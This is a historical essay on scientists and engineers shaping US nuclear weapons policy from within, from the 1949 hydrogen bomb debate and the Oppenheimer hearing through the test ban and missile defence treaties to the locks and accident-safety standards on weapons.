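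In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked the commission to study making more bomb material and to intensify work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. But it said that the Super would carry the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. All eight members present hoped that nobody would develop the Super, and thought an all-out effort to do so would be wrong at that moment.

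They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex saying that a super bomb "should never be produced", whatever the Soviets did. They argued that if the Soviets attacked with a super bomb, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, signed a second annex. They condemned the weapon more harshly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more cautious policy. They wanted the President to declare the weapon wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, but didn't explain what to do if Moscow refused to join.

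The commissioners split three to two in their memorandum to Truman, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed developing the weapon at that time. Smyth argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the weapon and announce it. Dean warned that publicly renouncing the weapon could give the Soviets a monopoly.

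Meanwhile Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence were campaigning for the hydrogen bomb, along with Lawrence's Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez, Strauss and some Pentagon officials. Their most useful ally was Senator Brien McMahon, whose bill the atomic scientists had worked hard to pass and who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Some of the committee's members visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and came back enthusiastic. The commissioners told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project".

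Truman asked Lilienthal, Acheson (now secretary of state) and Louis Johnson (the defence secretary) to advise him. They recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, though Lilienthal objected. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would try to build it.

### Why unanimous advice failed

The committee was less united than it looked, agreeing only that the country should not start an all-out programme immediately. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who missed the meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the idea of a huge effort but could not conclude that the country should refrain. Fermi reluctantly accepted that America would have to build the weapon if the Soviets did. His position was fairly close to that of Dean and Strauss, who also wanted to approach the Soviets first.

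The committee also had no technical grounds for opposing the Super. Its members gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. If they had concluded that it couldn't work, few politicians could have argued with them. Their objections were moral, diplomatic and military, but *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) noted that the law had set the committee up to advise on "scientific and technical matters". Truman had generals and diplomats to advise him on other matters. He could also find distinguished physicists who supported the Super, so following the committee's advice would have meant choosing between experts.

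Because the debate over the hydrogen bomb was secret, only a small circle knew about it, and its opponents could not fill Washington with angry young physicists, as scientists had successfully done in 1945. The committee asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but Truman told the public only after he had decided. Publicity might not have changed his decision, since Americans had just learned that the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb.

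Holding back was also politically riskier for Truman than building the weapon. If he held back and the Soviets built it, voters would blame him for leaving the country exposed, but hardly anyone would notice if he built a weapon that nobody needed. The committee may have been right that atomic bombs were deterrent enough, but to follow its advice Truman would have had to take that political risk on the strength of a military judgement by scientists.

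Following the advice would not necessarily have prevented an arms race in hydrogen bombs. The United States tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. Stalin was unlikely to keep a pledge without inspections, for the same reasons that the Baruch Plan failed. But the commissioners told Truman that the Super might not greatly increase the damage America could inflict by 1956, so waiting might have done little harm. Stalin died in March 1953, and a delay of a few years would have given his successors a chance to respond.

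### Hans Bethe goes back

The commissioners had told Truman that an all-out programme would need scientists' support, which they doubted it would get unless scientific leaders agreed with the policy. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, was among those whose refusal could have mattered most.

Teller tried to recruit Bethe to work on the hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1949. Bethe was tempted, but turned him down after talking to his friend, the physicist Victor Weisskopf, about what a war with such weapons would be like. They agreed that even the winners would not have a world worth preserving. After Truman's announcement, Bethe joined eleven other physicists in asking the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. His public writing about the weapon included the lead article in the April 1950 issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic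 Scientists.

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Bethe went back to weapons work. He later said he had at first hoped to prove a hydrogen bomb impossible, which would have ended the race for everyone. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work, and Bethe reasoned that the Soviets could find it too. He also thought somebody else would do the work if he didn't, and that he might be a force for disarmament from inside Los Alamos. Looking back, he said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

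He was less replaceable than he suggested. Somebody else would have done the calculations, but few people could have done them as well, so he probably brought the bomb forward a little. His hope of having influence from inside was better founded, because he later became an important government adviser on a nuclear test ban. It is hard to say whether that influence outweighed his contribution to the bomb. But his return shows how fragile a collective refusal can be, because the outbreak of war changed his mind without any change in government policy.

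### The Oppenheimer hearing

In 1953 Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and that December it suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The letter of charges came from Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had forwarded Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, whom the government had known about for years. But the letter also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and discouraging others from working on it.

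A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in private in the spring of 1954. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, used the 1949 report against him. In the exchange printed in Time's *National Affairs*, Oppenheimer admitted that his annex had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Robb also produced Seaborg's letter to challenge Oppenheimer's claim that the committee had been unanimous. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. Bethe, Rabi, Conant and Bush defended Oppenheimer.

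The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. At the end of June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners agreed by four to one, with Smyth dissenting. The majority said they were judging his character and associations, not his opinions on the bomb. That cannot have reassured other advisers, who knew that a lawyer had questioned him at length about confidential advice he had given at the government's request.

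Rabi told the board that officials who no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice could simply have stopped consulting him. By taking away his clearance, they also showed other advisers that they could be punished for dissent. Conant may have been punished too, since by some accounts his opposition to the hydrogen bomb lost him the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences. Nobody can count the advisers who kept quiet after 1954, because unspoken objections left no record. The hearing did not silence everyone. Hundreds of Los Alamos scientists signed a protest, many of Teller's colleagues shunned him for his testimony, and Bethe and Rabi went on advising the government.

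Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision on the grounds that the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly.

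## Science advisers and weapons laboratories in the test ban and missile defence disputes

In the summer of 1957, President Eisenhower heard about nuclear weapons mainly from people who wanted to keep testing them. Lewis Strauss still chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and Oppenheimer had not advised the government since his 1954 hearing. On the morning of 9 August, Eisenhower discussed the next series of tests with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, but would not decide until he had heard from Strauss. Strauss noted in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957) that the President approved the tests that afternoon.

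TIME reported that in June Strauss had taken Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills, physicists from the Livermore laboratory, to see President Eisenhower for 45 minutes. Many people wanted to stop tests because of fallout, the radioactive material that explosions scatter. The physicists told Eisenhower that with a few more years of testing they could make "clean" hydrogen bombs that produced almost no fallout. He repeated their argument to reporters two days later.

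Livermore's own director, Herbert York, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb, and he first wrote to an official about it in October 1956, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. A bomb that heavy would make a poor missile warhead, so the armed forces were unlikely to want many. But Eisenhower had no scientist on his staff who could have told him this.

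### A second source of advice

Truman set up a committee of scientists inside a defence planning office in 1951, according to the American Institute of Physics' *United States. Science Advisory Committee*. Isidor Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, chaired it when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Eisenhower soon invited the members to the Oval Office for what Hans Bethe called an "unforgettable hour" (quoted in Rigden, 2007, *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*). In November he made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), his full-time science adviser. The committee became the President's Science Advisory Committee and reported directly to Eisenhower. Killian later said Eisenhower felt he had not had adequate scientific advice before (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Killian, 1986*, American Archive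 of Public Broadcasting).

Rabi had already challenged the Livermore physicists in front of Strauss. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Office of the Historian, 1957) records that on 29 October he told Eisenhower that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. Rabi's case for a test ban was military. His committee believed that a nearby nuclear explosion at high altitude could ruin Soviet warheads, a weakness that early American warheads had shared. If the Soviets kept testing, he argued, they would discover the remedy. Eisenhower liked the idea of stopping while the United States was ahead but worried about allies and public opinion. Rabi then said he was only asking for a study, and Eisenhower told the rival scientists to meet and settle the matter.

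The committee also worked on military projects. A memorandum to Killian from the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) lists among its actions a study of how to use electrons trapped in the earth's magnetic field for military purposes, which scientists carried out at Lawrence's own laboratory. Such work probably made it easier for Eisenhower to trust the same people when they recommended restraint.

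### How a test ban became discussable

In January 1958 Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban, and Bethe chaired the working group. That spring the advisory committee concluded that a ban would favour the United States because it had the better weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) records that by June Dulles was telling Strauss he wanted to be able to suspend tests once the Pacific series was over.

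The main objection to a test ban was that the Soviets might cheat. In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect secret tests. They agreed that about 180 monitoring stations on land and ships could detect most explosions above five kilotons (a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb) if inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing and negotiate. Both sides stopped testing that November, and the pause lasted until the Soviets resumed in September 1961.

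The pressure for a ban came from outside the committee. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March 1958, and allied governments were uneasy about fallout. But a president who wanted to respond would have had great difficulty doing so if all his experts had told him that cheating was easy. The committee gave him respectable technical grounds for a policy he already found attractive, which Szilard and the General Advisory Committee had not been able to do for the policies they favoured.

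The conference also shifted the argument to detection, which meant opponents could hold up a treaty by finding new ways to hide a test. American tests in Nevada that October showed that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Then Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who worked with Teller, calculated that exploding a bomb inside an enormous cavity could reduce the shock by a factor of up to 300. Bethe checked the theory, accepted it and had to present it to the Soviets, even though it hurt the chances of the treaty he wanted.

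Teller, who had become director of Livermore in 1958, worried that he had lost his access to the President. He told Strauss he was prepared to resign if a statement he was planning made his position impossible. When Strauss suggested writing to Eisenhower, Teller replied that the staff would pass the letter to Killian, and the President might never hear of it or might get only a brief, disparaging summary. Teller, at least, thought the new committee had made it harder for the laboratories to reach Eisenhower.

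### The 1963 treaty

By early 1963 the two sides were arguing about a few on-site inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections and three automatic earthquake-detecting stations on Soviet territory. The United States and Britain asked for seven of each. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had already said two to four inspections would be enough, but Kennedy denied it.

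They then agreed on a treaty that needed no inspectors. Each country could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space from outside the other's territory, so the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned those tests but still allowed underground ones. Kennedy wanted officials to avoid any test preparations whose disclosure might spoil the negotiations in Moscow, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963).

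Teller testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy had promised vigorous underground testing and well-funded laboratories to win over the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff. The laboratories therefore got the programme they needed to go on designing weapons, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963.

The treaty still did some good, because people stopped breathing and eating new fallout from American, Soviet and British tests. It did much less to slow the arms race. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) reproduces a warning that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, sent to Kennedy before the treaty. McNamara thought a complete ban would make it harder for new countries to get the bomb, while a ban only on tests in the atmosphere would have a "more limited" effect and would leave testing respectable. Kennedy had also wanted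 the complete ban. After the partial treaty, the Soviets withdrew their offer of inspections, and much of the public lost interest once the fallout had gone.

### Soviet scientists and Pugwash

American advisers can help explain why the United States agreed to a treaty, but the Soviet government had to agree too. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists also influenced their leaders and that contact with Western colleagues helped them do so. Much of this contact took place at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings on nuclear dangers that began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos and was not allowed to tell his colleagues why, ran the conferences for their first sixteen years.

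The automatic stations are one of Evangelista's better examples. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists proposed sealed instruments that could record tremors without foreign staff. Khrushchev offered three such stations that December. The sequence suggests that the scientists gave him a proposal he could use, although it did not lead to a complete ban.

Soviet scientists had much less freedom than American scientists. Officials decided which of them could travel and could later contradict what they said. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that in June 1960 the American secretary of state regretted that Moscow had disavowed what its own scientists had just said about joint research on detecting tests. Evangelista argues that scientists found it hard to influence a centralised state, but that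 a leader who did listen could change policy quickly. This fits Khrushchev fairly well, but it is often hard to tell whether a leader was taking a scientist's advice or using the scientist to deliver a message he had already chosen.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried several times to restrain its testing. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, asked him to write about the effects of the American "clean" bomb. Sakharov went further and estimated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths. In 1961 he passed Khrushchev a note against resuming tests. Khrushchev replied in front of other guests at a banquet that scientists should leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then worked on the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviets tested that October. The next year he tried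 and failed to stop a test that he thought duplicated another.

Sakharov's one possible success came soon afterwards, when a colleague suggested reviving the idea of a test ban that exempted underground tests. Sakharov took it to the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, who liked it. Sakharov was proud of this for the rest of his life. But Eisenhower had proposed a similar treaty in 1959, and the Americans and British had done so again in 1962, so Khrushchev did not need Sakharov to think of it. At most, Sakharov helped make a Western proposal acceptable in Moscow. Like Bethe, he was very good at the weapons work he wanted to limit, and he had stayed partly because he hoped to be useful.

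### Ideas behind the missile defence treaty

The next dispute was about weapons meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Many strategists came to think these weapons would make war more likely, even though they look harmless.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim could still fire back the remaining 100, which is enough to destroy the attacker's cities, so neither country gains by attacking. Now give one of them a defence that can stop 100 missiles. It would hardly help against a full attack of 1,000, but it could stop the 100 missiles fired back by a country that had already been hit. The defence is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first. Its rival has reason to build more missiles, or in a crisis to fire before it loses them. Strategists called a situation "stable" when neither side had such incentives.

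In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler traced how this idea got into policy. He described the people behind it as an epistemic community centred on RAND, Harvard and MIT. RAND's analysts worked out much of the theory of deterrence. A joint Harvard–MIT seminar brought strategists together with physicists who had worked on weapons. In 1960 and 1961, its participants and their associates published most of the books and articles that later specialists treated as the founding texts of arms control. Several members then took government posts, including Jerome Wiesner as Kennedy's science adviser and Henry Kissinger as Nixon's national security adviser. Leo Szilard never worked at RAND or in government, but Adler counted him as an important influence because he had thought of many of these ideas early, including opposition to missile defence, and passed them on to people with access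 to government.

In Adler's account, the community developed the ideas, then American officials adopted them, and then the Soviets accepted them. Moscow's change of position is the best evidence for the last step. In June 1967, President Johnson and McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, but he thought it was absurd to object to weapons that protected people. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors at each.

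According to Evangelista, American scientists argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, and most of the Soviets there rejected the argument. The two sides kept debating it over the following years, including in a smaller Soviet-American group that met between conferences, and some of the Soviets changed their minds. In 1967 Sakharov asked the Soviet leadership for permission to publish an article supporting limits on missile defence, and it refused. The next year he made the argument in an essay that circulated illegally and appeared abroad, and he lost his access to secret work. His case is weak evidence that scientists influenced the 1972 treaty, but other Soviet scientists who had heard the same arguments stayed on good terms with their government.

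### Other explanations for the treaty

Missile defences were expensive and probably wouldn't have worked. An attacker could add cheap decoys or more warheads, and each would use up a costly interceptor. In January 1967 Johnson asked all the past and present White House science advisers whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether to build it. None recommended it. But Johnson was under pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs, and that September McNamara announced a smaller system, supposedly to defend against China. As in 1949, the President built at least some of what his scientists had unanimously opposed.

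Domestic politics then turned against the system. People living near the planned sites objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs, and in August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme. Nixon saw that Congress might never pay for a full system, so he gave up little by agreeing not to build one. He also wanted better relations with Moscow. The Soviets feared that American technology would outpace their own defences. In June 1968, a few days after the Senate voted to fund the American system, they announced that they were ready to talk. The timing suggests that the threat of an American defence influenced them at least as much as the argument against missile defence.

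These explanations do not make the experts irrelevant. Cost and technical doubts can explain why a country doesn't build a defence, but not why it asks its rival to promise not to build one either. To ask for that promise, somebody had to believe that the rival's defence would be dangerous, and people in 1967 disagreed about this. Adler's community also supplied many of the technical doubts, since the physicists who explained decoys to the Senate often also attended the seminars and Pugwash meetings. Without them, Nixon and Brezhnev would probably still have agreed on something, but it seems less likely that they would have chosen to leave both countries almost undefended.

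It is harder to judge how much the treaty reduced the danger. It probably kept the United States and the Soviet Union out of a race between missile defences and extra missiles built to overwhelm them. But both countries added thousands of warheads to their missiles in the 1970s, largely by fitting several to each one, which the treaty did not prevent.

### Wilson's criticism of "stability"

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, takes a much less flattering view of these experts in his recent book, *Strange Stability*. According to an admiring review (Matias, 2026), Wilson thinks they followed a doctrine of "development without deployment", arguing in public against putting new weapons into service while research on those weapons continued and provided income for some of them. He also thinks the word "stability" hid more than it explained, because experts could make it mean whatever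 they needed at the time.

Wilson's most striking example is a 1968 Scientific American article on missile defence by Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who also sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. The article made both men famous as insiders who had spoken out against a weapon. Wilson found that their draft had supported the system and that the magazine's editors turned it into an attack. Both men also had contracts with weapons makers, and later scientists who admired their independence did not know this.

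This matters for judging insiders because the article has often served as a model of how they can do good. If Wilson is right, the editors deserve much of the credit, and Bethe and Garwin had an undisclosed interest in continued research. But the contracts do not make the argument about decoys wrong, and a physicist with a contract to develop missile defences would not obviously profit from helping to stop their deployment. The 1972 treaty fits Wilson's doctrine only partly, because it allowed both countries to keep developing defences at fixed sites on land but banned even the development of defences at sea, in the air and in space.

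Wilson's criticism is strongest against the claim that the strategists were neutral experts. They had helped build the arsenals, and a theory that based peace on a large, well-protected missile force was convenient for them because their careers depended on such forces. Someone with no stake in these forces might have asked sooner why either country needed 1,000 missiles.

### The end of the committee

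Nixon disbanded the committee in 1973 (American Institute of Physics, *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*), soon after the negotiations ended. The official purpose was to simplify the White House staff, but many scientists thought he was punishing them. Several members had publicly opposed his missile defence system, and Garwin had testified in Congress against the supersonic airliner that the administration wanted. Both explanations may be true, since a president has even less reason to keep an office he has no use for if its members help his opponents.

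The committee had depended on Eisenhower's wish for a second opinion, and no law required his successors to seek one. Its members also had limited room to protest, because an adviser who speaks in public may sway one vote in Congress but will make the President less willing to confide in the next adviser.

### The laboratory directors and President Carter

Underground testing continued with few limits. In 1974 Nixon agreed to ban underground explosions above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, he wanted to stop testing altogether. By the end of that year the Soviets had agreed to a treaty with no end date.

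Carter still had a science adviser, the earthquake expert Frank Press, but no committee of outside scientists. The directors of the two weapons design laboratories, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, told Carter's officials that they could not be sure old weapons would work unless they tested them. James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, who was responsible for the laboratories, arranged for the two men to see Carter.

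That meeting lasted almost two hours. Agnew later told Mulkin in an interview that he had no doubt "Roger and I turned Carter around". *The View from San Diego*, by Mulkin, gives his evidence, which was that they had made so many enemies on the other side. Agnew also said that the directors persuaded Carter not to introduce the treaty.

The documents support only some of this. On 20 May 1978 Carter decided to seek a five-year test ban instead of a permanent one. The directors' warnings contributed to that decision, as did Britain's proposal for a fixed term. The directors, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs then complained that nobody had consulted them about the five-year term, and Carter cut it to three years. Brzezinski's *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, which Carter marked "ok", justified the shorter ban by the need for confidence in the stockpile. It added that Carter intended to resume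 testing afterwards unless studies showed that testing was unnecessary.

The Joint Chiefs and the Department of Energy, which supported the laboratories, had wanted to allow explosions of three to five kilotons during the ban. Carter allowed only experiments below a hundred pounds, tens of thousands of times smaller. Brzezinski's papers in Burr show that in September 1978, after this lobbying, Carter was still inclined to go ahead with the three-year treaty. Agnew and Batzel had helped to weaken the treaty, but by then they had not turned Carter against it.

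Others opposed the treaty independently of the weapons laboratories. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) shows that the Joint Chiefs were already against a complete ban in March 1977. They later used the laboratories' authority to support their position. In the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, from May 1978, their acting chairman gives two reasons for opposing a ban: the laboratory directors' opinion and doubts about detecting cheating. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, also blamed the fear that the Senate would reject the treaty. Carter's advisers did not want a fight over testing to endanger a larger agreement on missiles, and neither treaty had a chance after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Herbert York, a former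 director of Livermore who was by then Carter's test ban negotiator, said that "all was lost" after the invasion.

The laboratories' technical argument was also mixed up with concern for their own future. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President’s Assistant*, Schlesinger (1978) preferred a three-year test ban to a five-year one because it would delay the loss of people who could design weapons, and said it would be hard to persuade good staff to stay. He thought a defect in an important weapon was unlikely during those three years. Agnew told Mulkin that people believed laboratory staff because they had "nothing personal to gain". Staff had no shares to sell, but a permanent ban would have ended much of their work.

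Other insiders disagreed with the directors. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) backed the five-year ban and disputed that the country had to keep its weapons laboratories going indefinitely. That August, Garwin wrote to Carter with Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, and Carson Mark, who had led its theoretical physicists. They told him that the laboratories could keep weapons reliable by inspecting them and rebuilding faulty parts to the original design. Carter thus had expert support for the stronger treaty, but only the serving directors were responsible for the stockpile.

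### Ray Kidder and the end of American testing

In the 1980s, supporters of a test ban in Congress asked Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, to examine the stockpile's past problems. He reported in 1987 that most faults found by testing were in weapons that designers had not tested properly before deployment, and that careful rebuilding could keep well-tested designs reliable. Livermore sent Congress a rebuttal by other staff. Kidder later wrote about weapons safety as well. Legislators who could not check secret claims could now see that weapons designers disagreed about them.

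Soviet pauses in testing gave those legislators their opportunity. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped tests from August 1985 until early 1987, and again in October 1991. In 1992 Congress suspended American tests for nine months and ordered a complete halt by the end of September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then. It allowed up to 15 more tests before the deadline, but only to address specific safety or reliability problems. President George H. W. Bush signed the law very reluctantly.

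In the spring of 1993 the laboratories and Britain asked for all 15 tests. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, astonished her staff by refusing to approve them until she understood the issues. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who opposed testing, describes the meeting she held. He knew he was not an expert on weapons design, so he had suggested that she also invite Kidder, who had retired by then.

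They questioned the tests one by one. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine warheads, to keep an accident from scattering plutonium, and the Navy had already rejected it because of the extra size and weight. The laboratories also didn't seem to have a specific worry about any weapon's reliability. Even so, two other outsiders wanted the tests to go ahead. Sidney Drell, a physicist who had advised the government for decades, thought the laboratory directors would support a permanent treaty only if the tests took place. Schlesinger, back as an adviser, wanted Britain to be able to test and thought the United States might as well test too.

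O'Leary was not persuaded. As von Hippel remembers it, the director of Sandia then told her that the laboratories could agree with her if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still wanted tests, but President Clinton sided with O'Leary and announced in July that the existing weapons were safe and reliable.

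Kidder's influence is easier to see here than most dissenters'. O'Leary had no background in nuclear weapons and was about to contradict the people who designed them, and Kidder could explain to her why the proposed tests failed the conditions in the law. But he was arguing for something that Clinton and large majorities in Congress already wanted, and the law required the laboratories to justify each test. The same arguments had failed with Carter. The main source for what each person said at the meeting is the memory of von Hippel, who was also on the winning side.

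The laboratories had to give up nuclear tests but received substantial funding in return. The White House protected at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, and Livermore, which some officials had considered unnecessary after the Cold War, got a $3.5 billion laser facility. By 2019 spending on nuclear weapons was well above Cold War levels, although the United States had about 80% fewer operational weapons. Von Hippel thinks poor management explains some of the increase.

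Despite the money, the laboratories gave the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty "lukewarm support at best", in Burr's words. Clinton signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The reasons included uncertainty about the stockpile, doubts about detecting violations, and a Republican campaign to collect votes before a proper debate. On the technical question, the laboratories moved towards Kidder's view. By 2008 most people in the weapons programme had come to believe that they could keep the existing designs reliable indefinitely without testing them.

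## Engineers who made nuclear weapons safer from within

The scientists who argued over testing and missile defence wanted to limit what governments did with nuclear weapons. Other insiders, most of them engineers, accepted that the weapons would exist and tried to keep them from exploding by accident or without permission. They are the closest nuclear counterpart to the safety teams at AI companies.

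At first the engineers accepted a lot of risk. *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* (Hellman) describes a study that considered accidental explosions an acceptable risk if they killed, on average, about as many Americans a year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. A year later, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a RAND study, proposed putting locks on the weapons and adding more sensors that would keep a warhead from firing unless they detected signs of authorised use.

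### Locks on the weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Europe, and the law required Americans to keep custody of them. Late that year members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected bases in eight countries and found that Americans often had little real control over the weapons. Chet Holifield, who led the inspection, later called it "just a token custody" in a closed session with the country's top general (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos physicist who later lobbied President Carter against a test ban, was advising the committee and suggested an electronic lock that only Americans could open, in case mutinous officers seized a weapon.

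The laboratories soon had a prototype lock to show the committee. To unlock the weapon, two guards connected a decoder to it by cable and entered a four-digit code. Each guard knew only half the code. Engineers call this kind of lock a permissive action link. When Jack Howard of Sandia demonstrated one to military officers, they told him it was interesting but solved a problem they didn't have.

President Kennedy disagreed with them. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to lock them. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft that were ready for immediate take-off. The most expensive, at about $23 million, covered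 every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces. Kennedy chose the most expensive option in June 1962 (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would discourage troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis. He acknowledged that they could not fully protect a weapon that a foreign power had seized and had time to work on. He also noted that commanders could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make it as ready to use as before. This option made the locks easier for the military to accept, but a guard with the code could use the weapon without permission.

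That September, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Holifield's committee that the locks were useful in some places. But he feared that an attack might destroy a headquarters or cut communications, leaving American troops with weapons they couldn't unlock. The committee largely agreed. It had wanted to keep allies and saboteurs from using the weapons, and thought locks on American ships would only cause delay.

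In March 1963 the White House gave the locks for nuclear weapons in Europe the highest national priority. But that August, in *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Department of Defense put off deciding whether to lock the Minuteman missiles based in the United States. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years. Officers had some reason to distrust the engineers' devices. The batteries in early locks ran down without warning, and in the mid-1960s a faulty safety mechanism left the Navy with almost no confidence that one of its submarine warheads would work.

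### The dispute over the eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, said the missiles eventually got an electronic lock, but that the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. If so, the lock gave no protection against the crews themselves.

After the press reported this claim in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon replied that no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) quoted the denial but repeated that, before 1977, crews could not launch until they had set a panel to eight zeros.

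Blair knew the procedure firsthand, though only for two years, and the Air Force had an obvious reason to deny it. The press reports said the practice began in 1962, which looks too early because in August 1963 the Defense Department still had not decided whether to lock these missiles. The rest of Blair's account may still be right.

### One switch at Goldsboro

A lock against unauthorised use does not necessarily protect a weapon in a crash. In early 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs, each about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) explains that both bombs were set to "safe". But the break-up triggered mechanical steps that normally required a person, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to an explosion.

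One bomb came down by parachute and landed intact. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe (Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013)). Another Sandia engineer said that such switches had moved by accident in about thirty other incidents.

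In the 1960s many weapons engineers found such accidents reassuring, because each time some safety device had worked. Bill Stevens, whom Sandia put in charge of a new safety department in 1968, at first shared this view but changed his mind after reading the accident reports. Fires had reached 23 weapons without setting off a nuclear explosion, but this was weak evidence that the weapons were safe. Even if each fire had a one-in-ten chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would be about a 9% chance of no explosion in 23 fires.

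### The one-in-a-million standard

Sandia had long promised that the chance of an accidental explosion was no more than one in a million. Stevens noticed that nobody had said what this applied to. If it applied to each weapon, and the country had 10,000 weapons, the chance that one of them would accidentally explode was about one in a hundred.

In January 1968 another B-52 crashed, near Thule in Greenland, and scattered plutonium over the ice. The military then worked with Sandia's engineers on a clearer standard. The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion could be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and no more than one in a million in each accident, such as a fire or crash.

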